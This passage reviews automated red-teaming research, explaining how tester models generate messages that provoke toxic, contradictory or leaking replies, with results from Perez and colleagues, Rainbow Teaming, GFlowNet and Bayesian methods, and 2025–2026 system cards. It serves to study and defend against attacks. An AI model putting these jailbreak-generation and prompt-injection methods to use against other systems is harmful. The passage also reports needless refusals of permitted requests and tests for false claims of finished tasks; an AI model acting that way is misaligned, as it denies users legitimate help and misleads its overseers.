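Zhang and colleagues reached a similar goal by training a version of DialoGPT in reverse, so that it read a reply and wrote a message that might have come before it. They did not train it against any chatbot's scores. Their model resembles the earlier reply-to-message model of Liu and colleagues, but they used it to produce many provocative messages and did not require the chatbot to repeat the original reply.

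The researchers started with 14,302 crowdworker messages that had drawn unsafe replies at least half the time from each of the three chatbots. The reversed model read one reply from each chatbot to every message and wrote one new message for each reply, 42,906 in total. About half of these, 22,069, also drew unsafe replies at least half the time from all three chatbots, according to automatic classifiers. Further rounds for less common subjects increased the collection to 122,692 messages.

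On average, the messages in the enlarged collection were more toxic than the original ones, with a score of 0.57 compared with 0.47. For users who want subtler messages, Zhang and colleagues offer a way to reduce toxicity while keeping the messages effective. It relies on Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{reply} \mid \text{message}) = \frac{P(\text{message} \mid \text{reply})\,P(\text{reply})}{P(\text{message})}$$

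The unsafe reply has a fixed overall probability, so a message makes the reply more likely if the message is much more probable before that reply than it is in general. As the reversed model writes a message, it favours words that raise the ratio of these two probabilities and avoids words that are likely under a second model trained to write toxic messages.

A polite question that leads naturally to a nasty answer scores well on both counts, while an all-purpose insult doesn't, because it is toxic and could come before almost any angry reply. The method needs a supply of unsafe replies but not the chatbot's weights.

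### Results for contradictions

Yu and Sagae used the same artificial state to look for contradictions, without the hostility penalty. They trained it on human-written conversations from DECODE, the contradiction dataset described earlier, and evaluated it on DECODE's conversations between people and chatbots. When this had little effect, they trained new states directly on the evaluation conversations.

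| Source of messages | Contradictions (raters) | Contradictions (judge) |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot with no artificial state | 12.56% | 18.24% |
| Gradients, trained on human-written conversations | Not rated | 17.86% |
| Rewards, trained on human-written conversations | Not rated | 19.55% |
| Gradients, trained on the evaluation conversations | Not rated | 19.68% |
| Rewards, trained on the evaluation conversations | 28.14% | 25.49% |
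| Messages selected by people | 65.33% | Not scored |

The gradient method failed in both settings. This would make sense if it had triggered unsafe replies mainly by writing hostile messages, because inconsistency, unlike hostility, doesn't readily carry over from a message to the reply.

Rewards worked only when the search trained on the same conversations used for evaluation. In that case, the raters found contradictions in 28.14% of the replies, compared with 12.56% for BlenderBot without the state. These percentages are consistent with 56 and 25 contradictions in 199 examples. The approximate 95% intervals are 22% to 35% and 9% to 18%, so chance would not readily explain this increase either.

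Training on the evaluation conversations would normally be a serious flaw. Yu and Sagae defend it by saying that the search never saw human labels or the messages people had written for those conversations. They also chose when to stop training by how natural the messages remained, not by which version scored best. The defence is reasonable for a developer who wants to find as many faults as possible in a fixed set of conversations, because the search only needs to work on that set.

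It doesn't show that the learned state would provoke contradictions in new conversations. Only the version trained on human-written conversations tested that, and it raised the judge's score by little more than one point. The two sets differ in style, so a state trained on other human-bot conversations might have done better, but Yu and Sagae didn't report such a test.

The reward was also unreliable because this judge, as described earlier, did poorly on human-bot conversations. It must often have rewarded messages that didn't lead to contradictions or missed ones that did. The raters' figures are more trustworthy because they don't depend on this judge, but a search with a better judge might have found more contradictions.

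Yu and Sagae describe the messages selected by people as an upper bound. These messages came from the collection of DECODE, in which annotators had already marked the replies as contradictory. The interval for the messages' 65.33% rate is roughly 58% to 72%, far above the best search. But the comparison includes only people's successful attempts, so it is weak evidence of how often a typical crowdworker succeeds.

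It is odd that the figure isn't closer to 100%. Yu and Sagae's raters may have been stricter than the original annotators. If so, differences between raters may explain some of the variation in contradiction rates across studies.

### Short context and repeated phrases

Part of the difficulty with contradictions came from BlenderBot's 128-token limit. Yu and Sagae cut the training conversations to three utterances to fit. They also kept BlenderBot's usual minimum of 20 tokens per utterance, which made its test messages longer than human-written ones. Longer messages leave less room for the earlier conversation, so the claim that BlenderBot was meant to contradict could be cut off.

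The context limit could also have caused contradictions, since BlenderBot can't stay consistent with earlier claims that are no longer in its context. The measured rate therefore can't be applied to current assistants, which have much longer contexts.

Longer training raised the reward further but made the messages less coherent and more alike, though they still responded to the conversation. By about step 80, the tester had begun to repeat certain phrases. Its messages often began with words such as "They should" when it was searching for unsafe replies, and "How long have you" when it was searching for contradictions. Neither the KL penalty nor the penalty for hostile messages prevented this repetition.

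Yu and Sagae limited this by stopping training before the perplexity of the messages drifted more than 1.5 from its starting value. On the safety evaluation, the messages still ended up between 1.8 and 3.5 points above BlenderBot's usual perplexity of 16.1. The reported failure rates therefore depend on how much naturalness Yu and Sagae chose to give up.

Yu and Sagae are fairly hopeful about the repeated phrases. They suggest that longer training might uncover natural phrases that cause trouble in almost any conversation, much like the nonsense string for GPT-2 but in readable English. Such a phrase would be valuable because it would reveal a general weakness. However, a repeated phrase might equally lead to replies that the judge misclassifies. Human ratings of replies from these later stages of training could show which explanation is right, but the published ratings cover only the earlier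 stopping points.

All of these results come from one small chatbot, and the learned state can't simply be moved to another because its values are meaningful only within the hidden states of the BlenderBot version that produced it. A developer could send the finished messages to a different model, but Yu and Sagae didn't test whether they would still work. Training a new state requires white-box access to the model that writes the messages. The reward depends only on the text of the reply, so a separate tester model could learn from it without access to the target's internals.

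## How can one language model write tests for another?

Perez and colleagues used a tester model that exchanges only text with its target, so the same method can test any chatbot. The tester was usually Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, and the target was Gopher's chatbot version. A 1.4-billion-parameter version of Gopher, trained on the crowdworkers' conversations in Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, judged the replies. Each test was a single opening question, except in one experiment with whole conversations.

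### Four ways to write the questions

The simplest method relies on Gopher's ability to continue a document. Perez and colleagues gave it the heading "List of questions to ask someone:" and the number 1, and Gopher wrote a plausible first item. A program cut off everything after the first question mark and discarded items that had none. Because Gopher's output is partly random, repeating this produced half a million different questions, many of them about work, family, romance or hobbies. Of these, 18,444 drew offensive replies.

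This method needs no examples of successful questions, and the team could usually find a suitable instruction for a new subject within minutes. It also produced the most varied questions of the four methods. But fewer than 4% of the questions drew an offensive reply, and the method did not use those questions to improve the tester.

Perez and colleagues next added five of the earlier questions to the list in the instruction, so that Gopher would continue with something similar. They drew the five at random, with the probability of choosing a question $x$ given by

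$$P(x) \propto e^{r/T}$$

where $r$ is the judge's probability that the reply to $x$ was offensive. The temperature $T$ determines how strongly the draw favours successful questions. Suppose that 4% of the questions have a score of 0.9 and the rest have 0.05. With $T = 1$, a successful question is only 2.3 times as likely to be drawn as an unsuccessful one, so about 9% of the examples would be successes. With $T = 0.1$, the value the team used for Gopher, it is almost 5,000 times as likely, and successes would make up more than 99%.

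The examples doubled the share of offensive replies to 7.7%, with little loss of variety. The five examples change from one question to the next, which probably helps. In a separate trial with a 7-billion-parameter tester, lowering $T$ from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of offensive replies from 5.4% to 13.4%. Variety hardly changed, but the share of questions that were themselves offensive rose from 7% to 36%. With the instruction alone, the small tester drew offensive replies 4.3% of the time and wrote more varied questions than the large one, so a tester doesn't have to be as big as its target.

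Fine-tuning changes the tester itself by training it further on chosen examples. Perez and colleagues trained Gopher for one pass through about 16,600 questions that had drawn offensive replies. Its new questions drew offensive replies 8.7% of the time, only one percentage point more than with examples in the instruction, and were less varied. One possible reason for the small gain is that this training treats all the chosen questions alike. Because the chatbot's replies are partly random, some of those questions may have succeeded by luck and would seldom do so again.

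The team trained the fine-tuned tester further with reinforcement learning, which let it keep trying new questions. The reward was $-\log(1-r)$, where $r$ is the judge's score, so scores of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 gave rewards of 0.7, 2.3 and 4.6. An item without a question mark received −3. A KL penalty kept the tester close to the fine-tuned model, and the team tried three values of the penalty's weight, $\alpha$.

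| Method | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Self-BLEU (higher means more repetition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42 |
| Instruction with examples | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44 |
| Fine-tuning | 8.7% | 9.0% | 50 |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha = 0.4$ | 13.9% | 13.5% | 52 |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha = 0.35$ | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79 |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84 |

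With the strongest penalty, the questions were roughly as effective and as varied as opening questions written by crowdworkers. Reducing $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.3 tripled the share of offensive replies but caused the collapse described earlier. The questions then typically asked what the chatbot would do if it were invisible, which led it to talk about spying on people.

This was a real weakness, but reinforcement learning probably didn't discover it, because questions about being invisible were already among the 18,444 successes from the plain instruction. The tester had trained on most of those during fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning made it ask about invisibility far more often. A developer who wants to find new kinds of failure might do better to sample more questions with the plain instruction. A tester whose questions often cause failures is more useful for imitating a determined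 user or for collecting many examples of a known fault. Later methods try to get both variety and a high failure rate by rewarding variety directly.

Even with the weakest penalty, the tester didn't rely entirely on offensive questions. Since 42.3% of the replies were offensive but only 18.9% of the questions were, at least 23% of the questions were inoffensive and still drew an offensive reply.

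All of these figures depend on the judge, which was biased by its training data. In those conversations, the crowdworker always spoke first and was trying to provoke the chatbot, so the judge had learned to flag odd-numbered turns more readily. It initially flagged 3.5 times as many questions from the testers as replies from the chatbot. The team then added "Hello" as a separate turn before each question, which made the question the second turn, and the number of flagged questions fell by a factor of 3.5.

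The judge may have made other errors that are harder to notice. If it wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless replies, more than half of the 18,444 flagged replies would be false alarms.

### From a list of failures to a diagnosis

A list of 18,444 failures is too long to read and doesn't show what is wrong with the chatbot, so Perez and colleagues grouped the questions by meaning. They represented each word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for related words, and averaged the lists for the words in each question. The k-means algorithm then sorted the questions into 100 clusters by repeatedly assigning each question to the nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the average of its questions.

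Some of the clusters pointed to specific faults that would be hard to identify from the 3.7% failure rate alone. One cluster contained questions about what the chatbot would do if it could steal anything and escape, or had a day without rules. The chatbot tended to accept the premise and describe something unethical. In another, questions about embarrassing moments led to vulgar answers. The team suggested adding examples to the chatbot's training data or introduction in which a speaker rejects a premise or declines to answer.

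A cluster may be large because the tester often asks that kind of question, so size alone doesn't show that a weakness is serious. To judge that, a developer would also need to know how many similar questions drew harmless replies.

Perez and colleagues took harmless replies into account by calculating, for each noun phrase the chatbot used, how often a reply containing it was offensive. The figure was 82% for "an idiot" and 48% for "this joke". Some of the offensive replies with "this joke" repeated a joke about dyslexic people that appeared 546 times in Gopher's training data, so a developer could delete those copies before training the next version. The team also suggested blocking the worst phrases, which would be quicker but less precise, since the judge classified 18% of the replies containing "an idiot" as inoffensive.

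### Testing for other harms

The same procedure can test for other harms if the developer changes the instruction, the judge or both. To look for leaked training text, Perez and colleagues kept the 500,000 questions and replaced the judge with a program that searched for 13 consecutive words from the training data. It found them in 1,709 replies. In 821 of these, the passage occurred only once in the training data, so Gopher could reproduce text without repeated exposure to it. Outsiders can't easily run this test on a commercial model, because they would need a copy of its training data.

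To look for contact details, the team changed the instruction to request questions about a person's phone number, and checked the replies with a program that recognises the format of phone numbers. Of 100,000 replies, 3,206 contained a phone number. The chatbot had made up many of them, but 479 of the 2,790 different numbers appeared in its training data. In one reply, it gave a hospital's number as its own.

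Using Gopher as both tester and target may have helped with this kind of test. When the team asked for questions about email addresses, the tester once named a specific organisation or person whose address the chatbot had memorised. A tester trained on different data might not have generated that question.

Detecting unequal treatment of groups requires comparing replies. Perez and colleagues had the tester write group names and, separately, questions with a blank for the name. They put 918 groups into the same questions and compared how often the replies about each group were offensive. The chatbot was more often offensive about white men than about Jains or Sufi Muslims. The team attributed this to the chatbot's introduction, which described it as respectful and inclusive, and which they thought led it to favour minority groups at the expense of majorities.

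However, the tester had modelled its questions on hateful ones from crowdworkers. The chatbot may have challenged a hateful premise more readily when it concerned a minority, so the difference might be smaller with neutral questions. The tester's list of groups also included gnomes and people who like brunch. The team recommended that a person review any bias found this way.

### Model-written tests in 2025 and 2026

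Developers still use a tester, a target and a judge, but they now give the tester and the judge much more detailed instructions. In Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the testers are Gemini models that receive safety policies, topics in the news and problems from past use. They see nothing of the target except its replies. Other Gemini models judge these replies against the policies, and the testers use the scores to improve their attacks. Policy experts write some of the policies, and Gemini drafts others for people to review.

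This system produces thousands of useful examples an hour, which Google uses for both training and evaluation. It also searches for unhelpful replies, so a model can't easily score well by refusing everything. Between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the violation rate fell from 43.5% to 24.3% for dangerous content and from 8.9% to 6.1% for helpfulness. These rates are far higher than ordinary users would see, because the testers were trying to cause violations. As in Perez and colleagues' study, the testers and judges may share the target's blind spots.

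Anthropic has used model-written messages to replace tests that had become too easy. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), its report on testing the model before release, Anthropic says that recent models scored nearly perfectly on its 6,000 handwritten messages. The company therefore generated 140,000 new messages, half harmful and half harmless, spread evenly over 14 policy areas. It then reworded them to make the harmful requests less explicit and to give the harmless ones elaborate justifications or an academic setting.

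The new messages were in English only, so the fairest comparison is with the English results on the handwritten set, although that set also covered explosives:

| Model | Unsafe replies, handwritten | Unsafe replies, model-written | Needless refusals, handwritten | Needless refusals, model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.89% | 0.82% | 0.37% | 0.04% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.52% | 0.72% | 0.22% | 0.83% |
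| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.40% | 1.60% | 0.04% | 8.50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.00% | 1.38% | 0.04% | 6.01% |

The new harmful requests were barely harder than the old ones, but the new harmless requests exposed a fault in Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 that had hardly shown up with the handwritten messages. In one example, a supposed medical student gave a long account of an upcoming presentation and then asked about common symptoms of chemical exposure. Sonnet 4.5 treated the detail as a sign of deception and declined to answer, while Opus 4.6 answered.

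Single-message scores also depend on the instructions a model receives before the conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. The model's replies to harmful requests were harmless 94.67% of the time without any such instructions, and 99.53% of the time with the instructions used on Anthropic's own website. The grading was deliberately strict. In one case, the model refused to name a drug dose but explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic describes this pattern as a failure, although some health workers would probably approve of the advice.

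OpenAI reuses successful attacks to test later models. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it tested the model against jailbreaks (messages designed to get around a model's safety training) that had worked in earlier rounds. It then ran new rounds with its latest tester models. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreaks seeking help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

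*CART* (2026) uses the result of each test to help choose the next one. It starts with a broad range of messages, then follows up on weaknesses and varies the wording. For every target on which the two methods could be compared, it found more failures than replaying a fixed list. The models that wrote the most effective tests were not necessarily the best judges, which is another reason to choose the tester and the judge separately instead of using one model family for both.

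Many current tests also use more than one message. In Anthropic's conversation tests, policy experts describe a user's character, aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 writes that user's messages. To test Claude Sonnet 5.5 for honesty, Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and had another model check them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including flattery and false claims to have finished a task.

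## How can the search be kept from repeating itself?

Perez and colleagues' tester kept returning to questions about being invisible, and Yu and Sagae's tester began to repeat phrases. In both cases, training rewarded the tester for natural wording and for making the target fail, but not for variety. Suppose one message makes the target fail 90% of the time and another 89%. Always sending the first message produces a failure rate of 90%, while alternating between the two produces 89.5%. Maximising the failure rate therefore favours repetition, even if a thousand other messages work almost as well.

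The KL penalty weakens this effect. If $r(x)$ is the judge's average score for the target's replies to message $x$, the best possible tester under the penalty sends messages with probability

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \rho(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $\rho$ is the reference model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Take two messages that the reference model finds equally likely, with scores of 0.9 and 0.6. With $\beta = 0.1$, the tester sends the better one 20 times as often as the other. With $\beta = 0.02$, it does so about three million times as often.

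A stronger penalty preserves variety but keeps the tester close to a reference model that may be bad at causing failures. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, tried several strengths, and none gave both a high failure rate and high variety. They add that this reward doesn't favour messages the tester hasn't sent before, so even a fairly random tester can keep reusing a few messages that worked before.

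In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a tester trained with plain reinforcement learning drew toxic replies from Gemma-2b-it, a small Google assistant, 98% of the time by sending almost identical messages. But these messages worked on only one of ten other models.

### Measuring variety

Self-BLEU misses paraphrases, and it also rises with the size of the set, because a message is more likely to share phrases with a thousand others than with ten. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) therefore averages the score over 100 random subsets of 100 successful messages each, so that a tester that finds more failures does not get a worse score just because its set is larger.

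Embedding distance measures how much two messages differ in meaning. An embedding model turns each message into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and messages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine distance between two vectors is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Researchers usually report the average over all pairs of messages.

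The average distance between messages can hide repetition. Suppose a set has 50 copies each of two unrelated messages. About half the pairs have a distance of 1 and the rest a distance of 0, so the average is about 0.5. Another set has five copies each of twenty messages, with a distance of 0.5 between any two different messages. Its average is slightly lower, at 0.48, even though it has ten times as many distinct messages.

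Distance scores can also be high when none of the messages succeed. In one of Lee, Kim and colleagues' experiments, a tester's messages had an average distance of 0.85 but drew no toxic replies, while a more successful tester scored 0.68. It therefore makes sense to measure variety only among messages that succeed.

Even then, the embedding may respond more to the subject than to the method of attack. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of two requests that use the same method but differ in subject, because each asks for a satirical article attacking a different group of people.

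Coverage is the share of categories in which a tester has found a failure, and it shows a developer where to look. But it depends on the list of categories and doesn't count failures that fall outside the list. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) acknowledges that a different list of attack styles could change its scores. A tester can also reach high coverage by filling many categories with near-copies of one message.

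### Comparing two testers

Suppose that two testers each send 1,000 messages, and a judge sorts the failures into ten categories of harm. The figures are invented:

| | Tester A | Tester B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 60% | 20% |
| Categories with at least one failure | 2 | 9 |
| Failures in the largest category | 570 | 40 |
| Failures in all other categories | 30 | 160 |

The model fails three times as often on Tester A's messages as on Tester B's, but B's messages give a developer more to work on. If the developer fixes only the largest category of failures for each tester, the failure rate falls to 3% on A's messages and 16% on B's. A developer who had only A's messages might then think the model was nearly safe.

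B's coverage is less certain than its failure rate, because a single false alarm can make a category look covered. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, B's messages will produce about eight false alarms. It would be safer to count a category only after a person has confirmed several failures in it.

### Rewarding new messages

Hong and colleagues add three terms to the tester's reward:

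$$R(x) = r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(x)}{\rho(x)} - \lambda_E \log \pi(x) + \lambda_1 B_1(x) + \lambda_2 B_2(x)$$

The term with $\lambda_E$ is an entropy bonus, which rewards the tester for being less predictable. $B_1$ is the negative of the message's Self-BLEU score against every message written so far in training. $B_2$ does the same with the cosine similarity of embeddings. The reward for a message therefore falls each time the tester repeats it, until a new message gets a higher total reward even with a lower score from the judge.

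The tester was the smallest version of GPT-2, with 137 million parameters. Against Dolly-v2-7B, a much larger model that follows instructions, it drew toxic replies more often than a tester trained with plain reinforcement learning, and its messages were more varied on both measures. When the target was GPT-2 continuing film reviews, the failure rate was about the same for both testers, but the messages were still more varied.

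Randomness alone helped much less. With only the entropy bonus, embedding variety rose slightly and Self-BLEU didn't improve. Making the tester choose its words more randomly also fell well short of the full method.

Hong and colleagues' most noticed result is harder to accept. They reported 196 messages that drew toxic replies from Llama-2-7b-chat, a Meta assistant with extensive safety training. But a classifier decided which replies were toxic, and the four examples in the main text look harmless. In one, Llama politely tells the user that they can't become a doctor because they are a language model. The classifier rated this reply 94% likely to be toxic. Some of the 196 messages may have exposed weaknesses in the classifier rather than in Llama.

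Later comparisons were less favourable to novelty rewards. Lee, Kim and colleagues used a version of the method against Gemma-2b-it and Llama-2-7b-chat, with Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard as the judge, and found no toxic replies from either. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that rewards based on past messages encourage variety at first but work less well as training goes on. One possible reason is that an exact copy of one old message adds only 1 to a sum of thousands of similarities, so the penalty becomes relatively small.

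### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee, Kim and colleagues trained the tester as a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, instead of training it to maximise the reward. A GFlowNet should send each message with a probability proportional to its reward. If three messages have rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, an ideal tester sends them 50%, 33% and 17% of the time.

The reward combines toxicity with naturalness:

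$$R(x) = \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\log p_{\text{toxic}}(x,y)\big]\Big)\cdot \rho(x)^{1/\gamma}$$

Here $p_{\text{toxic}}$ is the judge's probability that the reply is toxic. Lowering $\beta$ gives toxicity more weight, and lowering $\gamma$ gives naturalness more weight. Training reduces the loss

$$\left(\log \frac{Z\,\pi(x)}{R(x)}\right)^2$$

where $Z$ is a learned constant. The loss is zero for every message only if the tester's probabilities are exactly proportional to the rewards.

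In theory, the best solution to the KL-penalised objective also spreads probability over many messages. The practical difference is largely in training, where a GFlowNet can learn from stored messages as well as those it is currently writing, so it can learn again from a rare success found much earlier.

Toxicity and naturalness were hard to balance, and the GFlowNet drew toxic replies from Gemma-2b-it only 12% of the time. Lee, Kim and colleagues therefore collected the messages from training that had scored well on both measures and trained a fresh copy of the original tester to imitate them, weighting each message equally. This raised the rate to 85%. In a similar experiment with Llama-2-7b-chat, the extra stage took about two hours, compared with 42 for the first. The final tester reached a failure rate of 63% with an average distance of 0.68.

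Plain reinforcement learning still made Gemma-2b-it fail more often, but the new tester's messages worked much better on the ten other models, drawing toxic replies between 23% and 77% of the time. Messages from a tester trained against Llama-2-7b-chat worked 65% of the time on GPT-4o, a much stronger OpenAI model.

The researchers also trained copies of Gemma-2b-it to refuse each method's messages. The copy trained on messages the GFlowNet produced after the extra stage was the best at resisting the other reinforcement learning testers, while none of the other copies could resist the GFlowNet's messages. This result is more convincing than a distance score because it shows that the variety improved a defence.

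*DiveR-CT* argues that proportional sampling gives the tester no incentive to look for new kinds of attack. The tester can sample a successful message at the right rate only after finding it, and the target's safety training makes such messages rare.

### Choosing which messages are worth sending

Every test message costs money if the target is a commercial model. Lee, Lee and colleagues reduce the number of messages by predicting which are worth sending. Their method, Bayesian red teaming, starts with a pool of candidates and sends a small random sample. It then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the judge's score for each unsent message and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. The search looks for the message $u$ that maximises

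$$f(u) - \lambda\,\text{Self-BLEU}\big(\{u\} \cup T^{+}\big)$$

where $f(u)$ is the judge's score for the reply and $T^{+}$ is the set of messages that have succeeded so far. The program can calculate the Self-BLEU term exactly, so it only has to predict $f(u)$. It adjusts $\lambda$ during the search to keep the successes varied.

The program sends the message with the highest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which the message's score would beat a reference value, counting shortfalls as zero. Suppose that the reference value is 0, that scores above it mean an offensive reply, and that we ignore variety for now. One message has a predicted score of −0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so it has almost no chance of succeeding. Another has a lower predicted score, −0.3, but its standard deviation is 0.5, which gives it a 27% chance of succeeding and an expected improvement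 of about 0.08. The program therefore sends the second message, updates its predictions with the result, and chooses again.

An alternative version also changes a few words in the chosen message. The table shows results for a three-billion-parameter BlenderBot, with 20,000 test messages per method and a pool of one million messages that a language model had written:

| Method | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU (higher means more repetition) |
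|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the pool | 0.8% | 51.6 |
| Tester with examples in its instruction | 7.4% | 49.6 |
| Fine-tuned tester | 12.0% | 58.9 |
| Bayesian choice from the pool | 10.3% | 50.8 |
| Bayesian choice with edits | 39.1% | 48.6 |

The two tester models had an advantage that the table doesn't show, because they used more than a million queries while the Bayesian methods used 20,000. They needed BlenderBot's replies to the entire pool to obtain their examples.

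Some of the successes came from offensive messages, so Lee, Lee and colleagues repeated the test with only inoffensive ones. A Bayesian version with edits still drew offensive replies 15.6% of the time, compared with 5.4% for the fine-tuned tester.

The search stays close to the messages in its pool, because changing a few words rarely produces a new idea. It uses Self-BLEU both to choose messages and to measure their variety, so the reported variety may be too high. A check with embeddings or human readers would have been useful.

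### Keeping the best message for each harm and style

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, build variety into the way they store messages. Their archive is a grid of ten kinds of harm and ten styles of attack, such as role play or misspelling. Each of the 100 cells holds the most effective message found so far for that combination. The search repeats five steps:

1. The program picks a stored message at random and a different cell to improve, favouring cells with weak messages.
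2. A language model rewrites the message, first for the new harm and then for the new style.
3. The program discards the result if its wording is too close to the original.
4. The target replies, and a judge compares the reply with the one that the cell's current message drew.
5. The message with the more harmful reply keeps the cell.

Because messages compete only within a cell, one very successful message can't displace all the others. A message can still be useful in another cell, since an attack that works for one crime may need only small changes to work for another. Versions of the search that started from scratch each time, or rewrote messages only within their own cell, did worse against Llama 2-chat 7B.

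After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the messages in the archives for Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B drew replies that GPT-4 classified as unsafe. For Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, two other small open models, the rate was 98%. These rates cover only the 100 messages left at the end, not all those sent during the search, so they can't be compared with the Bayesian method's 39%.

Step 3 was needed to keep the messages varied. Without it, the success rate against Llama 2-chat 7B rose to 99%, but Self-BLEU also rose from 0.42 to 0.79 (on a scale from 0 to 1), because the search reused effective messages in many cells. Coverage would not have revealed this repetition, since nearly every cell still held a successful message.

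Samvelyan and colleagues also compared their method with PAIR, which uses a language model to keep rewording an attack for one harmful request. Across 100 requests, Llama Guard counted 66 successes for Rainbow Teaming, covering 41 of the requests, and 14 for PAIR, covering 11. Another classifier counted eight successes for Rainbow Teaming and one for PAIR. Rainbow Teaming had more successes by both counts, but the number of weaknesses it found depends heavily on the classifier used.

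An archive also misses some weaknesses, even in its own categories. The team trained Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse messages from 12 archives, which reduced the attack success rate on three unseen archives from 92% to 0.3%. But when they reran the whole search on the retrained model, attacks succeeded 39% of the time on the same grid.

### Giving each message its own goal

Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI divide the work between two models. One writes many specific goals, such as getting an assistant to explain how to launder money, each with a yes-or-no question that a judge can use to check whether it was met. The other, the tester, learns by reinforcement learning to achieve whichever goal it receives.

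The tester makes several attempts at each goal and can see its previous ones. Its reward is a product:

$$R = R_{\text{success}} \times R_{\text{example}} \times R_{\text{variety}} \times R_{\text{length}}$$

$R_{\text{example}}$ applies to the first attempt and rewards similarity to an example message for the goal. $R_{\text{variety}}$ applies to later attempts and falls as a message gets closer to the most similar earlier one. The program first removes the part of each embedding that represents the goals, so that it compares style rather than subject. $R_{\text{length}}$ discourages padding, an easy way to make messages look different. Multiplying the terms prevents the tester from offsetting a very low score on one aim with a high score on another.

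The target was GPT-4 Turbo, and the testers were about the size of GPT-3.5. Both variety scores are average cosine distances, so higher is better:

| Method | Success rate | Variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example message only, no reinforcement learning | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Novelty rewards | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Generated goals, single attempt in training | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
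| Generated goals, repeated attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Generated goals, repeated attempts, rewarded for style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The last method succeeded 17 percentage points less often than plain reinforcement learning but produced much more variety. The averages come from only three training runs, and the novelty method's success rate had a standard deviation of 42 points. Beutel and colleagues read its messages and found them fairly uniform, although its variety score seemed high to them.

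However, the testers' messages mostly had little to do with their goals. The success rates come from OpenAI's general moderation classifier, which also supplied half of the success reward. When the judge scored whether the reply met the specific goal, success fell to 15% for the single-attempt method and 3% for the other two. Staying close to the varied example messages increased variety more than the separate goals did.

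The goals worked better in a second experiment, where they were the only measure of success. The testers planted irrelevant instructions in material that the target read while doing a task, and succeeded 32% to 42% of the time. This suggests that the moderation classifier had offered an easier way to earn the reward.

### Defining the failure after sampling the target

A varied search can still miss failures if its designers don't know what to look for. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, first sample the target's ordinary output. They group outputs with similar embeddings and take equal numbers from each group, so that common kinds don't crowd out rare ones. People then read the sample, choose labels and apply them, and the team trains a judge on the labelled sample. Finally, a tester learns to cause failures, with an extra reward for messages that differ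 from others in the same batch.

In one experiment, the team looked for false statements from a version of GPT-3. When they read the samples, they found that many were opinions or too vague to check, so they added a "neither" label to "true" and "false". Contractors then labelled 20,000 statements. A judge trained on these labels marked 30% of the original statements as false, compared with 74% of the text GPT-3 produced in response to the tester.

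For comparison, Casper and colleagues trained another judge on an existing collection of true and false claims. It marked 95% of the responses as false, but many were violent or toxic passages that made no factual claim, so the tester had found text that this judge misclassified. The judge that produced the 74% figure recognised only 44% of false statements in a validation set, so that figure isn't a reliable estimate of the true rate of false statements either.

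The reward for variety also affected whether the search worked. In another experiment, the tester raised the toxic share of GPT-2-xl's text from under 1% to 31%. Without the variety reward, it wrote little except "would" and "you" and drew no toxic text. In the GPT-3 experiment, the tester without the reward wrote exactly the same message in 61 of 100 samples. Even with the reward, the example messages for GPT-3 all concerned US politics, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some collapse remained.

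### Do the gains hold on current models?

The most capable targets in these experiments were GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, so the results don't show how much the methods would help against a 2026 assistant. Repetition is still a problem, since the general-purpose testers of 2026 described earlier also lost a little variety.

Newer work mostly refines the same ideas. *RainbowPlus* (2025) and *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* continue the archive approach. The latter had a recent open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, relabel the attack styles as a check, and its advantage remained. This makes it less likely that the advantage came from one style judge's errors, but the check did not test attacks against Qwen itself. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) still aims to sample in proportion to reward but changes the training loss.

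*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) removes the fixed grid. It groups messages into "species" by their text and uses these groups to help choose which messages to combine. This could preserve kinds of attack that nobody had listed in advance, although messages with similar text don't always use the same trick.

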